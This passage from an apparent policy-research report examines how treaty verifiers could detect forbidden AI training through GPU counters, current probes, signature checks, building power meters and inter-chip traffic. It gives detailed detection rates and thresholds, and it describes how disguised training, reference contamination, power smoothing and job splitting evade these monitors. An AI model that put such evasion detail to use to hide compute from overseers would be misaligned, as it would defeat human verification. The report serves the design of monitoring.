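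In both experiments the hardest case was a disguised form of LoRA. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the other three disguises when each was new to it. For the hardest case, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate was 48 to 88 per cent, reflecting differences between models. When they added a second test for the brief drop in current during an optimizer update, detection of this case rose to at least 98 per cent.

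That recovery is encouraging because it relies on something training requires. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the second test for a disguise they already knew, so the result doesn't show how well the test would work against a new one. They also set its threshold so that it raised no extra false alarms on the undisguised recordings. When they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others, it did raise extra false alarms.

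Kimpson points out that any classifier trained on labelled examples covers only the disguises the verifier thought of, and has to work on chips other than those it was trained on. Kimpson instead proposes comparing a chip's electrical current with recordings of the work its operator declared.

Training on several chips was easier to recognise. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised runs on machines with up to eight GPUs, even when the disguise was new. They attribute this to the traffic between chips, although none of their nine counters measures those links directly, so the classifier must have picked up the traffic's effects on the counters. They expect larger clusters to be distinctive too, but haven't tested any. Their disguises used standard training software, and an operator able to write custom low-level code might hide training better.

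Disguising training slows it down. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests on four models, training lost between 28.1 and 69.3 per cent of its normal speed, so the same amount of training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Rahman and Tajdari think such losses make hiding uneconomic at frontier scale, but the strength of that argument depends on where the treaty sets its limit. If the same losses applied to the reference fleet, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy every chip for 40 to 94 days instead of 29, which is a serious obstacle for a fleet that also has to serve a population. At the MIRI draft's general ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, a run would take 10 to 23 hours instead of 7, a delay that a determined state could easily accept.

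### What an alarm means where fine-tuning is lawful

Neither experiment tests whether a classifier can tell forbidden training from permitted training. All of Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings show existing models being fine-tuned, either with LoRA or by updating all the parameters, which a state could do lawfully under the MIRI draft. Rahman and Tajdari group LoRA, other fine-tuning and larger training jobs in one class called training. Both classifiers are therefore scored as correct when they label a lawful fine-tuning job as training.

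A little probability shows how much this matters. An alarm should change the verifier's estimate according to a likelihood ratio, the chance of an alarm if the suspicion is true divided by the chance if it is false. With Rahman and Tajdari's overall rates, the ratio for training against everything else is

98.9 / 3.06 ≈ 32.

One alarm is strong evidence on the first question. If the verifier initially put the probability that a chip was training at 50 per cent, an alarm would raise it to about 97 per cent.

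To distinguish forbidden training from permitted training, the verifier needs to know the probability of an alarm during forbidden training divided by the probability during permitted training. Nobody has measured this ratio, but it should be close to 1 because both kinds of training use the same operations. If so, a verifier that already knew the state was training something would barely change its estimate of the probability of a violation after an alarm.

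Researchers could label the examples more specifically. Heim and colleagues expect scale to help distinguish pretraining from fine-tuning. A classifier could plausibly learn to separate LoRA from training that changes every parameter, since their optimizer updates take different amounts of time. This would help a little with sorting alarms. It wouldn't resolve continued pretraining, where a permitted run and a violation can differ only in how long they last, so 30-second samples from the two would look the same.

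The alarms become more useful if the operator declares in advance which chips will fine-tune and which will only serve. Training on a serving chip would then contradict the declaration, whatever the size of the run. But the state could no longer use quiet hours on its serving chips for lawful fine-tuning without declaring each change.

A verifier could also add up the hours in which chips appear to be training, which would give an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model. At 40 per cent utilisation, a 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 69 million chip-hours on the reference fleet, so even a rough total would show whether such a run was possible. A 10²³ FLOP run takes only about 69,000 chip-hours. With a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, the fleet would appear to do slightly more training than that every day even if it ran only inference.

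The real rate could be higher or lower, because neither team tested a service with many users. For a state that serves its whole population, such a service is the permitted work that matters most. Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings contain only prefill, with no generation of answers. Rahman and Tajdari ran complete language models, but they name multi-user serving as a gap in their tests.

### Who controls the measurement

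So far the results assume that the readings are genuine. The counters and the probe differ most in how a verifier could know this.

Readings from a chip's counters reach the verifier through software. A cloud company monitoring its own customers controls that software and can reasonably trust the readings, but under a treaty the monitored state owns the chips and controls the software. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the state could report invented values or replay readings from permitted work. A better classifier would not solve this, because the data it classified would still be false.

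Rahman and Tajdari accept the point and say their results for this case hold only if the chip has three protections: a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, a way to sign the readings so that nobody can replace or replay them, and a secure start-up procedure for the monitoring software. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest basis for measuring a hostile operator's compute, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they remain accessible through firmware. The survey rates workload classification as ready for use with cooperative operators, but not yet with hostile ones.

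*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores a way to estimate how heavily a GPU is in use without trusting the chip's counters or the computer around it. This is a more modest goal than recognising training. The method runs small computations on the GPU and measures how quickly they finish and how memory responds.

An external probe avoids the operator's software, and the verifier can own it. But someone has to install it on the supply cables, protect it from tampering and probably keep watch on site. The reference fleet would need up to 100,000 probes, unless the verifier checked only a sample of chips. A probe also measures only one signal, compared with nine from the counters.

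The state may also object that probes could expose models and users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's architecture and weights from chips' physical emissions, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the internal routing of some models. An agreement would probably have to limit what the probe records and who may see it. The classifier works at much lower sampling rates, which leaves room for such limits, but the experiment didn't test what the slower recordings still reveal.

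A verifier can also check counters against external measurements. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with a meter at the wall socket. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew about 68 to 80 watts. During some disguised runs it drew 180 to 230 watts because the main processor was busier, and the GPU's power reading included none of this increase. A verifier with both measurements would have noticed something odd, even where the counters alone looked harmless.

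### Reinforcement learning mixes the two

Ansari warns that training and inference may become harder to separate as their designs converge. Reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating answers and learning from them, already combines the two.

In reinforcement learning, generating answers can take up most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent or over 90 per cent of each training step, depending on the workload. The software that generates the answers is the same kind that operators use for serving.

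Lawful national-language work already includes reinforcement learning that consists mostly of generating text. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes adapting two models to Cantonese. The main reinforcement-learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for continued pretraining and the other fine-tuning combined. In the part of the reinforcement learning that used the most compute, generation took 81 per cent of a typical step for the smaller model and 87 per cent for the larger. On these figures, roughly two thirds of the project's chip time went into generating text. A classifier that labelled every time window correctly would therefore label most of the project as inference, whereas under the MIRI draft the whole reinforcement-learning run would count as training.

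*Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026) explains that the pattern also depends on how the operator arranges the chips. Generation and training can take turns on the same GPUs, which then alternate between two signatures. They can also run on separate groups of GPUs, in which case the generating GPUs never show a backward pass or an optimizer update. Each generating GPU, viewed alone, looks like it is doing inference, so the verifier would need evidence linking these GPUs to the training group to recognise the run.

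Ordinary power-saving measures can change the signature further. Sharma and colleagues lowered the chips' clock speeds separately for generation and training, and one arrangement on H100s cut energy use per token by 28 per cent with almost no loss of speed. Clock speed and power are among Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters. Neither of the two classifiers was trained on reinforcement-learning runs, with or without such savings, so their accuracy on this increasingly common kind of training is unknown.

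## Laboratory test: comparing a chip's current with its declared work

A verifier could learn what the permitted work looks like on the operator's own chips and raise an alarm when a chip does anything else. This method needs no examples of forbidden work, and it makes secret training harder to hide. A classifier fitted to examples of training has to recognise whatever disguise the operator chooses, but with this method the disguise would have to resemble one particular job rather than merely look unlike training.

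### Recording the permitted work

The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart. An inspector gets temporary access to the operator's code and confirms that the chips are running an approved job, such as inference with a particular model. At the same time, the inspector records high-level measurements such as power draw or network activity. Scher and Thiergart call these recordings signatures. After that, the inspector checks only the measurements, and looks at the code again if they differ too much from the signature or if the operator changes its usual jobs.

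Scher and Thiergart expect a signature to depend little on the data. A model should produce much the same signature whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it on harmless requests without seeing the sensitive ones. However, they would need access to the code for every new type of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country, and concede that they may struggle to be sure that the code they see is the code that runs.

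Baker and colleagues would have the verifier obtain a job's expected signature by running the declared job on similar chips that it trusts, or have the operator calculate it from a model of the job. A chip-hour counts as explained if its signature matches that of a job the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution. The operator then has no recording session to tamper with, but the signature has to carry over from one set of chips to another. Baker and colleagues also leave open whether an operator could preserve a job's signature while using fewer chip-hours on it.

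Either version can use sensors outside the chip, which inspectors could add to existing data centres and protect against tampering, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

### One chip and 23 hours of current

Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested a signature check with external sensors, and ran one on a single H200 chip. A probe on the chip's auxiliary power supply recorded the current for 23.4 hours over 62 runs. All the AI work used a language model with 168 million parameters, about 1/400 the size of the largest Swallow models. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time.

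Kimpson cut the recordings into five-second windows and described each one with 25 features of how the current varied, ignoring its overall strength. The detector was an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and scores each window by how few splits separate it from the rest. Unusual windows take fewer splits and so get higher scores. Kimpson fitted the forest to declared work only, which makes it a one-class model. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold using other recordings of decode and idle time, at the score that 95 per cent of their windows stayed below. The recordings used for the fit and for the threshold together form the reference.

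With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including training that Kimpson had hidden in five ways. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of decode windows and 0.1 per cent of idle ones.

The same check was run continuously over a day of recordings, as a verifier would use it. It raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold. The day contained 188 scored episodes of hidden training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The check detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

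These are very good results, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours behind the false-alarm figure. The rest was less than half an hour of decode, with no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but over so short a period, the true rate could still be as high as about six an hour. The detection figure is better supported, although all 188 episodes hid training in the same way, and an alarm was already on when 47 of them began.

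The margin between permitted and hidden work was also small. The threshold was 0.629, and the closest hidden run never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold ranged from 0.545 to 0.641.

A classifier built with examples of training on the same chip did nearly as well and also detected all 188 episodes. Two classifiers that Kimpson rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings did worse when tested on three runs of one kind of hidden training. The one built with examples of disguised training caught all three runs but also labelled every window of declared prefill (prompt reading) as training, which would make it useless for monitoring a national service. The one built without such examples flagged only 2.4 per cent of prefill but missed one of the runs. Some of these errors may be due to the reconstruction, which reached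 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97 per cent.

The experiment omitted several conditions that a treaty verifier would face. The operator never adapted its methods to the detector. The tests also left out the disguised form of LoRA that lowered detection most for Gargiulo and Kulp and for Rahman and Tajdari, so the 99.9 per cent figure does not cover it. The experiment used a single chip, so there was no traffic between chips to observe, and nobody knows whether one probe could cover several chips.

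Model size may matter too. The detection rates count only windows that contain at least one complete optimizer step. A tiny model can easily complete a step within a window, but a large run can go much longer than five seconds between updates, and the rates do not cover the windows in between.

### Loud and silent failure

The reference is the check's only source of information about permitted work, so Kimpson tested what happens when the reference is wrong. The failure can be loud, meaning that declared work sets off alarms and the verifier notices, or silent, meaning that hidden training gets through while declared work still raises no alarms.

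If a declared job is left out of the reference altogether, the monitor raises so many false alarms that it is unusable, but the error is too obvious to mislead anyone. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. When the fit lacked prefill, the check flagged every prefill window.

Kimpson repeated the first of these mistakes by fitting the forest to decode alone, but now included idle time among the recordings that set the threshold. The forest had not been fitted to idle time and scored it high, which pushed the threshold up to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared decode, so an honest verifier and an honest operator could make this mistake together without noticing.

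The check also fails silently when the reference recordings contain training. If training is in the recordings used to fit the forest, the forest treats it as normal. Once ordinary training made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the check flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged all of a LoRA run. If training is in the recordings used to set the threshold, its high scores raise the threshold, and a small share was enough to hide one of the concealed runs entirely. Neither kind of contamination produced extra alarms on declared work.

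A verifier therefore has to witness the recordings and make sure that the operator can't train during them. It also needs positive controls, which are runs of known training that the monitor should flag. One control would have exposed the monitor that missed all 188 episodes, because that monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of known training. But when the threshold recordings included a little training, the check still flagged more than 99 per cent of openly run training and missed the concealed run. A useful control has to resemble the hidden work closely, so the verifier again has to guess how an operator might disguise training, at least when it tests the monitor.

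### When the permitted work includes training

An alarm from the signature check means that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm sounded 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged training that discarded every update and so produced no new model. The check doesn't determine whether a chip is training, or whether the training is forbidden. Under a ban on all training this would hardly matter, because the operator could never declare any training.

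A state that is allowed to fine-tune will declare its fine-tuning. Kimpson's experiment never treated training as permitted work, so the effect on the check has to be inferred from its results. If the verifier leaves fine-tuning out of the reference, every lawful fine-tuning job would trigger an alarm throughout its run. If the verifier includes it, the reference would contain training, which is the condition under which the check failed in the laboratory. This would happen even if nobody corrupted the recording, because the agreement itself requires the reference to include training.

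How much the verifier would lose probably depends on what the state declares. The LoRA run that stayed visible suggests that declaring some training doesn't necessarily hide all of it. A state that declared only LoRA might still be unable to hide full fine-tuning or continued pretraining, although Kimpson didn't test a reference whose only training was LoRA. If a state declares continued pretraining, detection is much harder because a forbidden run uses the same operations.

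*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* adds to the doubt. Its experiment, also on a single GPU, fitted a one-class check to power readings from the training of Llama models. The check then scored the training of Qwen models, which it had not been fitted to, as close to its reference, while inference and the training of an image-recognition network scored as further away. A verifier may therefore be able to recognise language-model training in general, but a reference that accepts a permitted training job would probably accept a forbidden one too.

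### Separate chips

The state could keep fine-tuning on a fixed group of chips and use the rest only for serving. The reference for the serving chips would then contain no training, and Kimpson's results would apply to them directly, within the limits of the experiment. The verifier would have to show that chips can't move between the groups and that the reference covers everything the serving chips lawfully do. Recording such a complete reference could take a lot of work. Kimpson declared one model in three states, whereas a national service may run many models under changing load, and the experiment didn't measure how much the recording work grows as the declaration covers more.

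The check can't reliably distinguish a lawful run from a violation among the fine-tuning chips, so the protection comes from limiting the number of those chips. Suppose the state sets aside 5,000 accelerators of the reference fleet. At 40 per cent utilisation they deliver about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day and would need 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. They would pass the MIRI draft's general ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days and its post-training ceiling in 14 hours. Confining fine-tuning to a small set of chips could therefore make a frontier-scale run impractically slow, but it does little to enforce the lower limits. It also doesn't settle how to handle reinforcement learning, because generating answers for training can look the same as generating them for users.

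### A signature for each declared job

The alternative is to record every declared training job separately and check whether the chips are running the job the operator declared for that hour. Scher and Thiergart seem to have had this kind of check in mind, since one of their examples of a permitted signature is the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

There is some evidence that smaller references work better than large ones. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared GPU programs with trusted recordings to detect attacks by outsiders. A single recording of a whole program was fragile because scheduling and different inputs changed the measurements, so each segment of the program was given its own reference. Under controlled conditions, the best results were 100 per cent detection with no false alarms. But the method relies on the chip's own counters and on markers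 that the program emits at the start of each segment, which is reasonable when the program's owner wants protection but not when the owner is the party under suspicion, as under a treaty.

Signatures of single jobs would work only if repeats of one job differed less from each other than a permitted job differs from a forbidden one. Repeats can differ a good deal. Kimpson found that decode stayed stable over five days when the reference covered several sessions, but a reference from about four minutes of one run flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of its own run. A fine-tuning job that takes one afternoon cannot be recorded on a second day, so inspectors would have to rehearse it beforehand or use the signature of a similar job. The Swallow project has adapted models from Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba, and each of these might need a new signature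 and another round of code access.

A matching current signature could support the operator's claim that a chip was running the declared training code on a model of the declared size. But even perfect signatures would not distinguish lawful continued pretraining from a run that is prohibited only because it goes on too long. The verifier would still have to count the hours and find out which weights each session started from.

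## Simulation: finding a training run in a data centre's power draw

Installing and guarding probes on 100,000 chips would be a big job. A meter on the cable that supplies a whole building is much simpler, and an inspector could install one without going near the computers. But its readings combine the power drawn by everything in the building, from the cooling system to the smallest fine-tuning job.

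### What an energy total can show

Hourly or yearly electricity use reveals little about whether chips are training. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured H100 servers running several AI jobs and used the results to simulate a year at two data centres. With 80 per cent of the servers in use on average, the centre that trained and fine-tuned models drew 59 per cent of its rated power, and the one that answered users' requests drew 66 per cent. Other jobs could easily close or reverse this gap, partly because one of the two jobs at the training centre was an image generator whose power often dropped for long stretches.

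The daily pattern is slightly more informative. The serving centre's load followed its users' waking hours, rising after 9 a.m. and falling after 10 p.m. But at 80 per cent utilisation the servers were so often full that the pattern flattened, so a steady overnight load is weak evidence of training.

In principle, a verifier could estimate how many operations a chip performed from the energy it used, since every operation uses energy. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports a test of this on Nvidia A100 chips. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the data. Even with a perfect meter and a confirmed number format for the declared work, a verifier couldn't rule out hidden arithmetic worth between 0.41 and 1.16 times the chip's full capacity over the period. The lower figure comes from actual runs. The upper figure is a calculated worst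 case, and it can exceed 1 because some formats run faster than the declared one.

The worst case fell to 0.059 under many conditions, including re-running the declared work and assuming what kind of work the operator was hiding. If that result for one chip held for the whole reference fleet, which nobody has tested, an operator could still hide 5 × 10²³ operations a day. That would pass the MIRI draft's general ceiling in two days and 10²⁶ in about six and a half months. An energy total therefore sets only a loose limit on activity and does not identify it. Second-to-second variation in power draw contains more information.

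### Chips that work in step

In synchronous training, all the chips draw close to their maximum power while they process their shares of the text. Their power falls when they exchange gradients, because most of their arithmetic units are idle. In a large run, each cycle takes about a second.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) reports power readings from racks of H100s during a large production run at Microsoft. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz (cycles per second). According to the paper, power swings in such runs can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts, enough to worry electricity companies.

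Serving also proceeds in steps, but separate copies of a model answer different requests, so nothing synchronises their steps. If 10,000 chips pulse together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one chip, but if they pulse independently, most of the variation cancels out and the total is typically only about 100 times that of one chip, because it grows with the square root of their number. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) applies the same rule to separate training jobs in one building. Jobs that share a power limit can affect one another's timing, but by default this pushes them out of step. A big run should therefore stand out more clearly at a building's meter than the same number of chips working independently.

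### Following a wandering rhythm

The rhythm of a real training run varies because every step waits for the slowest chip. An overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours, and a test for one fixed frequency then misses the run.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency drifts. They had no recordings from a large data centre, so they generated artificial ones. Their model of training and fine-tuning came from Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, and they built their own model of serving. The detector, which they call a tracker, works as follows:

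1. It takes five minutes of meter readings and cuts them into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strongly the power varies at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. It compares each frequency with the median for that frame. The contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so a rhythm ten times as strong as the median has a contrast of 2.3.
4. It looks for the path through the 36 frames that collects the most contrast, choosing one frequency in each frame. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs 1 point, so the path can follow a gradual drift but gains little by jumping between random peaks.
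5. It divides the path's total by 36 and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, with Lⱼ for the contrast on the path in frame j and M for the total number of frequency steps moved,

score = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − M) / 36.

Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it. The tracker detected every undisguised run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 per cent at the largest drift they tried. A fixed-frequency test detected 98 per cent of steady runs but only 23 per cent at a moderate drift. These rates come from 200 simulated recordings of each kind, so the 1 per cent false-alarm rate is based on only two recordings and is a rough estimate.

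A fairly basic meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, or with averaging over a full second, detection fell to about a third. A meter with a filter that removes fast variation would need about 3.4 readings a second. Ordinary grid monitoring is far too slow, because utilities compare planned and actual use over 5 to 15 minutes, according to Choukse and colleagues. Even the one-minute steps in the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues would average out the rhythm.

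Several meters could also help detect a training run spread over several sites. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026), which studies the problem from the grid side, explains that each site's power draw then shows the rhythm of the same job. A verifier could look for matching rhythms across sites.

### Disguise and the length of a run

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, each meter would raise about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a test of the whole run. The test gives each window a number based on how unusual its score would be without a large training run. A score that 1 in 100 windows without a large run would reach becomes 5, and one that half of them would reach becomes 0.7. The test multiplies these numbers together and raises an alarm when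 the product passes 1,000. With no large run present, it raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise training, at 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95 per cent of five-minute windows at 43 of those settings. The table gives the results for the disguise that hid the most windows in those tests, and for a stronger variant they tried afterwards.

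| | Strongest disguise | Second strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in one five-minute window | 27% | 45% |
| Runs detected within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs detected within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs detected within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

Both disguises made training less efficient without slowing the chips, so the operator needed more compute to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues measured this overhead on a model with only 30 million parameters, and better settings reduced it from 93 to 81 per cent for the stronger disguise. The overhead for a frontier model is unknown.

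After a day, 26 of the 200 runs were still undetected. For 25 of them the evidence was not growing on average, so watching longer would not have helped. The undetected runs were concentrated among particular rhythms. The 87 per cent detection rate is an average over rhythms chosen at random, so an operator who could choose the rhythm would probably evade detection more often.

As with the disguises tested on single chips, the penalty is a serious obstacle only under a high limit. Even with a 93 per cent penalty, the whole reference fleet would reach the MIRI draft's general ceiling in about 13 hours, before the verifier had a full day of readings.

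### When the permitted work has the same rhythm

These tests check whether a site that claims to be serving is secretly running a large training job. A state that fine-tunes lawfully will declare some training, so the simulation includes a small amount. The main job, either serving or the large run, gets 90 per cent of peak computing power. Four small training runs share 5 per cent, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5. Removing these small jobs changed the tracker's detection rates by no more than two percentage points.

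Ten per cent of the reference fleet is about 10,000 chips, far more than the national-language projects used. Llama 3.3 Swallow, for instance, needed 256 chips, and A.X K2 needed 512. The verifier's task is much easier if the state divides the permitted share into many small jobs instead of using it for one big run. By the square-root rule, forty separate jobs of 250 chips would have a combined swing about one sixth as large as that of a single job on all 10,000.

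The frequency of swings in power draw doesn't separate permitted training from forbidden training. In the simulation, power draw cycles 0.3 to 0.7 times a second during fine-tuning and 0.5 to 1.5 times a second during training, so a 0.6 Hz cycle could come from either. Small training runs have the same frequency range as large ones.

Kimpson and colleagues also lowered the main run's share of the load in steps to 20 per cent, and the tracker still detected every run. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because the power taken from the main run went to the eight small training and fine-tuning jobs. With the main run at 20 per cent, each of those jobs would have 10 per cent. Power also drops further in each cycle of fine-tuning, by about 80 per cent of a job's peak compared with 30 per cent for training. The main run's power would therefore drop by about 6 per cent of the site's peak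 in every cycle, while a single permitted fine-tuning job's power would drop by about 8 per cent. At the original shares, these drops were 27 and 1 per cent.

The permitted jobs may therefore have contributed to the alarms in this test. Kimpson and colleagues don't say whether the comparison site without a large run also had more permitted training. If it didn't, the perfect score shows only that the tracker can detect a lot of training, most of it lawful. A verifier who calibrated the threshold on a site with that much permitted work would have to set it higher, and detection would presumably fall, but the simulation gives no figure for this.

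A large permitted run is an even harder case. If inspectors approved continued pretraining on half the fleet, that run would have the same rhythm as a forbidden run on the same chips and would trigger the alarm for as long as it lasted. The score can't distinguish the two runs, because it measures how clearly a rhythm stands out and doesn't estimate the compute behind it.

The verifier can learn a little more from the size of the swing in megawatts. With the simulation's values, a 10-megawatt swing could come from a training run with a peak of 33 megawatts or a fine-tuning job with a peak of 12.5. The verifier would then have to convert megawatts into chips, and rated power is a poor guide. The highest average in the measurements collected by *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) was 7.79 kilowatts for a server rated at 10.2. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that permitted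 training would trigger their detector, and that determining a run's size would require the energy total, which is itself a weak constraint.

If the compute ceiling is low, a prohibited training run could be small enough to go undetected. Each small job in the simulation uses 1.25 per cent of peak power, and the detection threshold is set to ignore jobs of that size. A training run on the same share of the reference fleet would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days.

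The rhythm would be most useful if the state declared when each large run starts and stops. A strong rhythm at any other time would contradict the declaration, and one that continued past the declared end would suggest that the run had exceeded its approval. But the tracker follows only the best path, so when two runs overlap, a declared run could mask an undeclared one unless the verifier extended the method to follow several rhythms at once.

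Serving can also trigger the detector. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on five kinds of simulated load that involved no training, including requests that arrived in regular pulses and a power controller that switched back and forth. All three classified at least 97 per cent of each kind as training. A national service that translates documents in large batches overnight might draw power in a similar pattern, so the verifier would need to know about such jobs before treating an alarm as evidence of training.

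### How realistic the simulation is

Published measurements support the simulated training better than the simulated serving. They suggest that large runs may have stronger power swings than Kimpson and colleagues assumed. In the simulation, the training load falls by about 30 per cent during each exchange of gradients. Choukse and colleagues describe chips that go from near maximum power to near idle, and according to *EasyRider* (2026), a design for smoothing such loads, large clusters may lose 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second.

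The choice of frequency range is less well supported. The tracker only searches above 0.3 Hz, but *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) gives a range of 0.05 to 1 Hz for sustained swings of tens of megawatts. The tracker could have missed the roughly 23-second (0.04 Hz) update cycle of AI Singapore's smaller SEA-LION v4.8 run. A verifier could search lower frequencies, but would need longer frames.

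The fine-tuning measurements by Vercellino and colleagues come closest to the permitted work of a national project. They used LoRA to adapt a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on 8 to 64 H100s and recorded the power every tenth of a second. The alternation between computing and communicating was visible at every size and became more pronounced with more servers. The variation in power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected when chips work in step. This confirms that even LoRA can produce fine-tuning rhythms and supports including them in the simulation. But their setup also moved data between the GPUs and the main processors during each step, which probably deepened the pauses.

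These readings came from the chips' own sensors. An outside meter would receive the signal through power supplies and other equipment, which could weaken it. Kimpson and colleagues use a simple model of that path and say its predictions need checking against simultaneous measurements on the chips and outside. They plan to record real training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the hardware. Their own readings from one A100 are of little use here, because a single chip has no others to wait for and its power varied by only about 0.4 per cent.

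The serving model has the weakest support, although it determines the false-alarm rate. Kimpson and colleagues based it on how serving software schedules requests and made its power vary strongly to make the comparison demanding, but they haven't checked it against real recordings. Vercellino and colleagues measured one server answering a steady stream of requests. Its power levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts, with sudden drops. Their recordings are public and sampled fast enough for the tracker, so they could provide a first check of the model, though one server can't show how thousands behave together.

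In practice, the verifier could calibrate the threshold using the site's own readings from a period known to be free of training. A state that fine-tunes every day might have no such period, in which case the agreement would have to provide for one.

### Smoothing for the grid

An operator may also have an innocent reason to remove the rhythm. Power swings can match the natural frequencies of turbines or transmission lines and damage equipment, so utilities limit how fast a customer's load may change. Choukse and colleagues cite, as an example, a limit on variation between 0.1 and 20 Hz, which includes the tracker's entire search band. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also cites grid-connection requirements that limit oscillating demand.

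Choukse and colleagues tested three remedies: extra calculations that fill the pauses, controls built into the GPU, and energy storage in the racks. The extra calculations slowed training by less than 5 per cent but wasted energy. NVIDIA has built the GPU controls into its GB200 systems, which can limit how quickly power changes and keep it above a minimum level.

Moderate smoothing would hardly reduce detection. When Kimpson and colleagues removed half the signal around a particular frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When they removed 90 per cent or more near the middle of the training range, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. They did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but accept that it would erase the rhythm from the meter's readings. Lawful sites may install the same equipment to protect the grid, so its presence wouldn't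 be evidence of concealment.

The verifier could respond by metering between the storage and the chips, or by metering the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the storage is in the racks, the verifier needs a meter in each rack. The racks that Vercellino and colleagues describe would hold about 32 to 48 GPUs, so the reference fleet would need 2,000 to 3,000 meters instead of a few. Smoothing inside the GPU is harder to get around because it steadies the chip's power draw before any outside meter can measure it.

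## Network experiments: traffic between chips in training and in serving

Training causes swings in a data centre's power draw because the chips exchange gradients. Equipment can smooth the power draw, but the gradients still travel through cables, where a verifier can measure the traffic or slow it down. Serving needs no such exchange because a finished model's parameters stay fixed. Its copies remain identical, and each can answer its own users without data from the others.

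### Gradients and tokens

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Their training estimate treats each node as holding a complete copy of the model. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 1.34 TB. In every training step a node sends its own set and receives the average. With a step every 10 seconds, that makes

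2 × (1.34 × 10¹²) / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

A node that serves the model only takes in questions and sends out answers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed 72 chips that each process 10,000 tokens a second, a generous figure, at two bytes per token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

They round the results to 10¹¹ and 10⁶, which differ by a factor of 100,000. A link limited to 1 MB a second would slow this busy serving node a little, but one set of gradients would take 15 days to cross it. A thousand training steps, few for a large model, would take over 40 years.

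A real training run can spread one copy of a model over more than a thousand chips. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter models are mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained on 2,048 chips, dividing the layers into 16 successive stages and spreading the experts over groups of 64 chips. One complete set of experts therefore occupied 16 × 64 = 1,024 chips. A boundary around 72 or 128 chips would cut through a copy of the model, and much of the traffic across it would be intermediate results instead of gradients.

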